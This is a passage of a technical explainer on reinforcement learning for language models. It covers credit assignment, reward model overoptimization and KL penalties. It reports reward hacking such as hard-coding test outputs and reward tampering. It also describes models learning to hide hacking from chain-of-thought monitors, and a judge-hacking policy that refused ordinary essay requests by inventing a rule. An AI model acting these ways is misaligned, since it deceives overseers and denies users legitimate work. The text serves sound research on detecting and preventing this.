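According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), training can be slow to credit an early search that made the run succeed if the only reward comes at the end. Some developers therefore also reward individual turns, for example when a search returns a relevant page. In the PPO setup described in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), each turn's reward goes on the last token of that turn, and the reward for the finished task goes on the last token of the run. Generalized advantage estimation then passes both back to earlier tokens.

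MT-GRPO does something similar without a critic. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, early turns get credit from their own reward and a portion of the final result, while later turns get credit mainly from the final result. The next table shows the calculation for four two-turn runs, with that portion set to one half and rewards normalized as in GRPO.

| Search useful? | Task solved? | Advantage of the search turn | Advantage of the answer turn |
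|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1.5 | +1 |
| Yes | No | +0.5 | −1 |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | +1 |
| No | No | −1.5 | −1 |

Plain GRPO would reinforce the useless search in the third run because the task succeeded anyway. MT-GRPO discourages the search while still reinforcing the answer. *Turn-PPO* points out that such methods often require developers to tune the weight on turn-level credit by hand. The guarantee for potential-based shaping also doesn't cover turn rewards, because their total varies between runs. If every relevant search earns 0.1 and solving the task earns 1, an agent can earn more from 20 searches than from solving the task.

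*Turn-PPO* leaves the reward unchanged but treats each complete response as one action and trains a critic to predict values between turns. Credit from the final reward therefore passes back through fewer steps. In a run with ten turns of 500 tokens each, token-level estimation with λ = 0.95 gives the final reward a direct weight of about 10^−111 at the first token. Turn-level estimation with the same λ gives it a weight of 0.95⁹, or 63%, at the first turn. The drawback is that all the tokens in a turn share the same advantage.

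*VETTA* combines turn-level and token-level credit, using a critic with one output that predicts values for turns and another that predicts values for tokens. It subtracts the mean token advantage in each response from every token's advantage, then adds the turn's advantage. If a turn has an advantage of 0.4 and its four tokens have advantages of 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting their mean of 0.1 gives 0, −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the totals are 0.4, 0, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is still 0.4, so the token estimates redistribute credit within the response without changing the turn's overall credit. *VETTA* reports strong overall task success on four agent benchmarks.

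Other methods differ in the information the scorer uses. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), SWEET-RL trains its critic with information that the agent doesn't have. If that information, such as a reference solution, is fixed before the run, the critic's prediction is still a valid baseline. TARL has a judge model grade each turn, so its credit assignment is only as reliable as the judge.

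### Choosing the discount factor

For a single answer, developers set the discount factor γ to 1 because any discount per token would penalize length. The problem is worse in an agent's run if the program also counts each token of tool output as a step. At γ = 0.999, 2,000 tokens of search results would cut the credit that earlier tokens receive from a later reward by 86%.

A discount per turn avoids this and makes sense where speed matters. It is also useful for tasks with no natural end. If an agent receives a reward of up to 1 per turn for keeping a server running, its return has no upper limit at γ = 1, but with γ = 0.99 the limit is 100.

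However, discounting can favour exploits. Suppose a coding agent can pass the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs on turn 2 or by fixing the program on turn 12. With γ = 1, both routes return 1. With γ = 0.95 per turn, the exploit returns 0.95 and the real fix 0.57. A fixed penalty per turn has a similar effect, because cheating is often faster than doing the work.

To reduce noise, developers can also use a γ below 1 when estimating advantages but still judge the policy by its undiscounted reward. This discounting biases the estimates against actions whose rewards come much later.

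### How reward reaches written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought c before its final answer y, and both are part of the rollout. The policy gradient is therefore

average of (r − b) · [ ∇log π(c|x) + ∇log π(y|x, c) ]

A reward based only on the answer still changes the reasoning. Two chains of thought that lead to the same answers with the same probabilities have the same expected advantage, so this reward gives the model no incentive to conceal a plan to cheat.

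This changes once the scorer also reads the reasoning. Suppose an exploit and an honest success each earn 1, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and the scorer subtracts 0.5 when the reasoning mentions the exploit. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, an exploit mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned exploit earns 1. A penalty meant to discourage cheating therefore makes cheating without mentioning it the best option.

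Google measured this effect in a small training run where the scorer could see the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

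If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half.

In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model's training. It is weaker evidence about why hacking itself increased, since that can also happen in ordinary training.

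OpenAI had also found, in 2025, that models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave when their reasoning is strongly supervised. Developers who know this have still scored the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for several such incidents. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally scored the reasoning in training runs for several released models, though it saw no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. The damage probably depends on how often the reasoning affects the reward, and how strongly.

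Hiding the reasoning from the scorer removes the direct incentive to conceal, but training can still make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase *controllability*, a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls this an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, because a model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to hide anything.

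## How over-optimizing a proxy reward is measured

The proxy reward rises both when a model improves and when it learns to exploit its scorer. To tell these apart, researchers score the model's answers again with a measure closer to true quality. Paying people to do this throughout training is expensive, so researchers typically use a stronger model, called the *gold* scorer, and treat its scores as the true quality.

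Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold scorer, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, scored its answers with both models, and plotted the scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

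Because the gold model supplied every label, the gap between the curves measures how badly the proxy learned the gold model's preferences. The experiment leaves out the error that arises because people sometimes prefer answers that only look good.

### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n is convenient to study because it needs no training and its KL divergence has a formula:

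KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n · u^(n−1), since any of the n samples could be the best and the other n − 1 must score lower. The average of log u is then −1/n, so

KL = average of log( n · u^(n−1) ) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

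The formula is exact only if samples never tie, which requires each answer to be very improbable and different answers to have different scores. Otherwise it is an upper bound, because an answer that the model often repeats covers a range of u, and merging outcomes in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Ties are rare among long answers scored by a reward model but common with a checker that gives only 1 or 0. With such a checker, if best-of-n picks at random among the tied answers, the divergence never exceeds log(1/q) however large n becomes, where q is the chance that a single sample is correct.

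In the three-answer example, best-of-n picks the exploiting answer if it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. It picks the weak answer only if all n samples are weak, and otherwise picks the honest answer.

| n | Honest (true quality) | Exploiting | Average proxy reward | Actual KL | KL from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
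| 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 3.17 |

True reward peaks at n = 4, but researchers disagree about where hacking begins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that definition, hacking starts at n = 36, although true reward starts falling at n = 5.

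Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so raising the exploiting answer's reward from 3 to 30 would change none of these probabilities. Under a KL penalty, the same change would make the exploit far more likely.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

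reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Halving b would move the peak to 16 nats and double its height. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the policy could optimize against them further before reaching the peak.

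Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar score, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimization. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. This comparison is weak evidence about current models because it covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

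Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected gold score by

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

If the variances are equal, half of every point gained in proxy reward is real improvement. The real gains are smaller than the proxy gains, but they never turn negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from moderately long answers that longer is better, and apply this to answers that are far too long.

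### How much more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws is only about σ · √(2 · log N) above average. Once the allowed KL divergence K passes roughly log(pM), where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt, increasing K further can't increase the true reward. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

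Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and tests on trained policies are left to future work.

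### Whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimization

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs because the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. It made runs settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

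*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) found something similar with judge models. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. All the policies trained against judges that scored answers without first reasoning ended up hacking those judges. Using the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, the researchers trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every run showed similar hacking.

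This shows that penalty weights at or above those common in practice can fail. A larger weight could still have worked, since a large enough one keeps any policy at the reference model.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives conditions under which a KL penalty should be enough. It models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Suppose the error is independent of quality and both have *light tails*, meaning that extreme values are at least exponentially rare. If quality also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

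The guarantee fails if the error is *heavy-tailed*. An error X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0, e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while their true quality is no better than that model's.

The proof uses a policy that rarely hacks but gets a very large reward when it does. If the policy raises the probability of an error larger than some threshold t to 10/t, these errors add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare such errors were to begin with.

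| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if it was 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence needed to reach the same reward shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats with the light tail. A KL penalty therefore does not protect against over-optimization in the heavy-tailed case.

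Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats but gain only about 0.02 in reward. These two models therefore seem to have light tails, though future reward models might not.

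Light-tailed error isn't enough to make a proxy safe, because the error also has to be independent of quality. Liu and colleagues' judges could give at most 9 points, which rules out a heavy tail, but policies still hacked them. In the three-answer example, the only large error is on an answer with no quality.

#### Where the penalty helps

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that a KL penalty clearly helped with some kinds of reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularization. The first row of the table gives win rates against reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

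| Source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model was 37.5% accurate before training, so training against the judge without a KL penalty nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. With a checking program, the model had much less to exploit, and there the KL penalty either made little difference or slowed learning.

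Ackermann and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, where a penalty that only stops the policy earlier shows no benefit. Stopping earlier does help a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps. Early stopping can't explain the whole difference, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped their reward-model runs early with and without the penalty. They also searched for the best penalty strength for each model. A KL penalty is therefore worth testing when the scorer is a reward model or a judge, but developers still need an independent measure of quality to choose its strength.

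### Alternatives to the KL penalty

*Gradient regularization* subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective:

J(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

This steers training toward *flat* regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks that depend on narrow details. In their judge experiment, for example, the unregularized policy got high scores by using excess brackets and invented HTML tags. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the program computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a tiny step along the gradient, then compares the results. This raised the time per weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

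The same idea may explain why resetting the reference model can work better than lowering β, even though in theory a reset only acts like a smaller β. On a summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and lowering β did not match this. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each phase, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

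*Pessimistic rewards* lower the score of unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its prediction error then serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

pessimistic reward = r(x, y) − λ · (prediction error)

This reverses the novelty bonus used for exploration, which rewards such errors. In the three-answer example, the method would have to take more than 2 points off the exploiting answer to put the honest one first. Yu and colleagues used the pessimistic reward to choose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On general reasoning problems, far from the mathematics the predictor had trained on, picking the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for combining the two and 1.7% for the reward model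 alone. They did not train a policy against the pessimistic reward, and training might find answers that are familiar to the predictor but that the reward model still scores too highly.

A third approach adds penalties written during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five updates and describe any undesirable habit the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked every new answer for the listed habits and subtracted 0.5 for each one it found. Without these penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story the policy wrote contained the word "galactic".

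The next table compares each method with optimizing the unmodified reward. The rows use different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Unmodified reward | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | Mathematics with a judge model, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 67.8% |
| Pessimistic rewards | Grade-school mathematics, best of 512 | 71.5% | 81.1% |
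| Written penalties | Counselling benchmark, end of training | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Written penalties | Creative writing benchmark, end of training | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Written penalties delayed over-optimization but did not stop it. The counselling score still peaked at 3.92 and then fell to 3.80. The penalties also work only on habits that the language model detects. The word "okay", for example, kept spreading until a penalty named it.

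### When a proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe however a policy optimizes it. Let J_1 and J_2 be a policy's average returns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

In other words, some change of policy improves one return and worsens the other. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the true order, though it treats some unequal choices as equal.

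Their main theorem is much less encouraging. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, the theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's probabilities. Two unhackable reward functions must then rank all policies in the set identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

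The three-answer example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a much better reward model gives the exploiting answer 0.1 instead of 3, still with 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the weak one. Now change the reference probabilities as follows:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Weak | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.701 to 0.706 while true quality falls from 0.70 to 0.69, so the pair is hackable despite the small error.

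Yet maximizing this proxy is harmless, because the best policy under it always gives the honest answer. The theorem implies only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make that change, that the loss will be large, or that the proxy's optimum is bad. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when limited optimization of a hackable proxy is safe.

The theorem also depends on which policies are possible. If a policy must always give the same answer, only three policies remain in the example. The improved proxy is then unhackable, since it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. A KL limit does not avoid the theorem's conclusion, because any positive limit still allows all small changes to the reference model.

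### Which training curves can reveal hacking

| Curve | If the model really improves | If it hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Rises | Rises |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises | Rises |
| Reward model's accuracy on its original test set | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Reward model's accuracy on the policy's new answers | Stays high | Usually falls |
| Gold score or outside benchmark | Rises | Usually falls |

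The original test set is uninformative because the policy no longer writes answers like those in it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses judges that, like the reward model in the three-answer example, are accurate on typical answers but overrate a few rare ones. The paper proposes having experts label answers that the policy would be likely to give after optimizing against the judge. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced hacking, but correcting it with labels on the original model's answers did not.

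Judges can't be ranked for resistance to hacking by their scores on a fixed test either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge, while the gold scores of policies trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring kept rising. Yet the larger judge agreed slightly more closely with the gold judge, 87.8 to 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

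An increase in the length of the policy gradient can be a sign of hacking, and measuring it requires no extra labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiment, the length increased as hacking began. It also increases in the three-answer example under the exact policy gradient. There, the length starts at 0.28 and falls to about 0.03 when the honest answer dominates and the exploit has a probability of 1%. It climbs to 0.71 when the two are equally likely, then returns to 0.03 once the exploit reaches 99%. A developer who looked only at the end of the run would therefore see a small, stable gradient. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the proxy reward can be wrong even in a flat region, in which case gradient regularization could encourage hacking.

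Even a gold score can rise without the answers improving. The gold scores of policies trained against Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly approached the maximum. The researchers read answers from one of these policies, a Llama model, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on good habits, it invented a rule banning essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy, and changing the gold judge's instructions did not stop it. The same model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5, on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

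## Words that mean different things in reinforcement learning and language model research

Language model researchers took most of their vocabulary from textbook reinforcement learning but gave several words a second meaning. Both meanings can appear in the same paper.

| Word | In textbook reinforcement learning | In language model research | A sentence that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A description of how the environment responds to actions | The neural network | "PPO is model-free." It trains a language model, but it doesn't predict how the environment will respond. |
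| Policy | The rule that gives each action's probability | The language model in training, or a company's written rules | "The judge penalizes answers that violate the policy." Here the policy is a set of content rules. |
| Value | The expected return from a state | Also what a person or a model cares about | "Training improved the model's values." The critic may have become more accurate, or the answers more ethical. |
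| Environment | Whatever responds to the agent's actions | A task with its prompts, tools and scorer | "The model trained in 500 environments." These may be 500 coding tasks with the same tools. |
| Episode | One run from start to end | One answer, or a whole conversation | "The model maximizes reward over the episode." The claim depends on where the episode ends. |
| Step | One action | A token, a line of reasoning, a tool call or a weight update | "Hacking began at step 100." This could be the hundredth update or the hundredth tool call. |
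| Agent | The system that acts and learns | A language model that calls tools in a loop | "The agent learns from its mistakes." Its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. |

The word *model* is especially confusing in compounds. In reinforcement learning, a *model-based* algorithm uses a description of the environment to plan ahead, while a *model-free* one does not. But in a language model paper, a "model-based reward" is a score that comes from a neural network instead of from a fixed rule. A model-free algorithm such as GRPO can therefore use model-based rewards.

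The same training run can have very different step counts, depending on whether a "step" means a weight update or a round of sampling. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 650 rounds with 16 updates in each, so the run had either 650 or 10,400 steps.

The length of an episode affects which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user in its first reply, which raises the ratings of its later replies. Those later ratings reinforce the flattery if the whole conversation is one episode, but not if each reply is a separate episode.

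### On-policy and online, off-policy and offline

*On-policy* and *off-policy* describe which policy wrote the answers, while *online* and *offline* describe when the program collects them. Online training collects new data as it goes, and offline training uses a fixed dataset.

| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE with fresh samples for every update | The first update on stored answers from the starting model |
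| Off-policy | Asynchronous training on answers several updates old | DPO on a fixed set of comparisons |

"We ran DPO on on-policy data" usually means that the starting model wrote the answers, so the data stops being on-policy after the first update. A developer who reads "online" as "on-policy" can make a more serious mistake in an asynchronous run, such as leaving out the importance ratios or assuming that a baseline adds no bias.

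### Rejection sampling and β

"We used rejection sampling with 16 answers per prompt" can mean at least three things, which have different effects on the 1% exploit in the three-answer example. A reward threshold of 1 raises the exploit's share to 1.4%, statistical rejection sampling toward the optimal policy at β = 1 raises it to 8.4%, and best-of-16 raises it to 14.9%.

The symbol β also has two opposite uses. When β is the weight of the KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Some papers instead write

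π_ref(y|x) · exp( β · r(x, y) )

so that β is the inverse of the penalty weight and a larger β lets the policy move further from the reference model. At β = 0.25, the exploiting answer has a probability of 98% under the penalty-weight convention and 1.7% under the inverse one. To find out which convention a paper uses, a reader can check whether β multiplies the KL divergence or the reward.

### Three meanings of reward

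The word *reward* causes the most confusion because it can mean the number in the update rule (the proxy reward), what the designers wanted that number to measure (true quality), or a goal that the trained model pursues.

Textbooks often treat the reward as the goal. This works well for a board game, where winning earns the reward and is also what the designers want. The general form of this view is the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

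A typical misleading sentence is "We trained the model to maximize reward, so it wants reward." The first "reward" refers to the proxy reward, and the second refers to a goal of the model.

The three-answer example shows why the second half doesn't follow. Suppose two policies always give the exploiting answer. One has learned a habit of writing in a confident, polished style, and the other predicts which answer the scorer will rate highest. Both earn a reward of 3 every time, so further training on this prompt would not distinguish between them. But if someone corrected the scorer and told both policies, the one that predicts the scorer would switch to the honest answer, while the one with the habit would keep giving the exploiting answer.

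### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained with reinforcement learning. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and he expected training would not normally produce one.

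Suppose a person trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, which were about trash. Later the robot may learn that the button produces reward. According to Turner, this knowledge gives it no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision the robot made for the sake of reward. To become a reward optimizer, it would have to make some decisions for the sake of reward, and training would then have to reinforce them.

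Turner also answered two arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on theorems that guarantee a learning algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward, but these theorems assume that the agent tries every action, which real systems don't do. The second is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that pursue it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mainly pursue other things.

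Turner allowed that an agent might care about reward a little, alongside other things. Training on a broad range of tasks might also reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking could help with all of them. Turner had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

### Objections and Turner's later reply

The strongest objection is that scorers are imperfect, so reward and task completion diverge in almost any real training run. When they do, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to score well will outscore one that tries to complete the task. In the three-answer example, trying to answer correctly earns 1 and aiming for the score earns 3. This is a good reason to think that training can weaken the goal of completing the task, but a weaker reason to expect reward to become the new goal, since the habit of polished writing also earns 3.

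Other critics thought the main point was correct but familiar. Earlier work on learned optimization had distinguished what a training algorithm optimizes from what the trained system pursues. One critic suggested always specifying whether a "target" belongs to the algorithm or to the policy, and never writing "the agent's target".

Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which was that other goals would form first because a system knows nothing about reward early in training. A language model has already learned about rewards and graders in pretraining, so it can reason about them from the first update, and training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

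Turner argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. Almost all observed reward hacking is specification gaming. Turner's 2022 argument did not rule this out, although many people took the spread of reward hacking as proof that the argument was wrong.

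Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its Claude model toward tampering with its own reward function. Claude tampered in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that setting, but a model could choose its actions to get reward without tampering. Turner accepts that researchers have no reliable way to test for such motives, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

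Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward hacking and *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model can do either without the other.

| | Hacks the reward | Does not hack the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Hard-codes the test outputs because it concludes that this will score higher | Decides against hard-coding because a grader would probably catch it |
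| Does not seek reward | A simulated boat goes in circles to collect points | Solves the task without considering the score |

This dispute is partly about words. Experiments can test whether a trained model's choices depend on what it believes its scorer rewards, but they can't decide whether to call the proxy reward an "objective" or whether hard-coding a test counts as "optimizing reward". In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that the current vocabulary is holding back alignment research. Betley prefers to describe models in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. This term leaves open whether the model "wants" anything.

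### What the policy gradient establishes about goals

The policy-gradient derivation shows that, on average, a small enough update raises the average proxy reward on the training prompts. It does not show that the trained model has a concept of reward or pursues it.

The derivation doesn't rule this out either. The model never receives the reward as an input, but it can often guess from the prompt, test files or its pretraining what a scorer checks. Its reasoning tokens are also actions, so if reasoning about the scorer tends to accompany higher scores, training can make that reasoning more common.

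For example, suppose 10% of a model's rollouts on a task mention the grader, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the others. The average reward is 0.51. If an update multiplies each rollout's probability by 1 + (r − 0.51), the share that mention the grader rises from 10% to 10.9%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates such changes with the *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary biology:

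change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if a rollout has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and the update multiplies the rollout's probability by ω. In the example, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009, which matches the increase of 0.9 percentage points.

The covariance does not explain why the trait spread. Thinking about the grader may have helped the model succeed, or it may just be more common in long, careful reasoning that would have succeeded anyway. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes simulations, small enough to calculate exactly, that keep the rewards fixed across several settings while changing the relationship between the trait and the answers. The reward curve was the same in every setting even though the trait followed different courses, so a reward curve alone cannot show which traits are spreading.

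Goals are even harder to track than visible traits. This form of the equation assumes that the same answer always has the same trait score. That is true of mentioning the grader, which anyone can check in the text, but not of goals, because different goals can produce the same text. Two models that assign the same probabilities to answers on every training prompt earn the same average reward, even if their goals differ. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. To tell such motivations apart, researchers have to put models in situations where the motivations lead to different actions.

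### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such situations by changing what models believe about their graders. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers fine-tuned models on about 4,600 invented documents for each desired belief, including memos, articles and transcripts in which the belief was true. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize this as a test. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but not how AI models behave, so that the models would have no behaviour to imitate.

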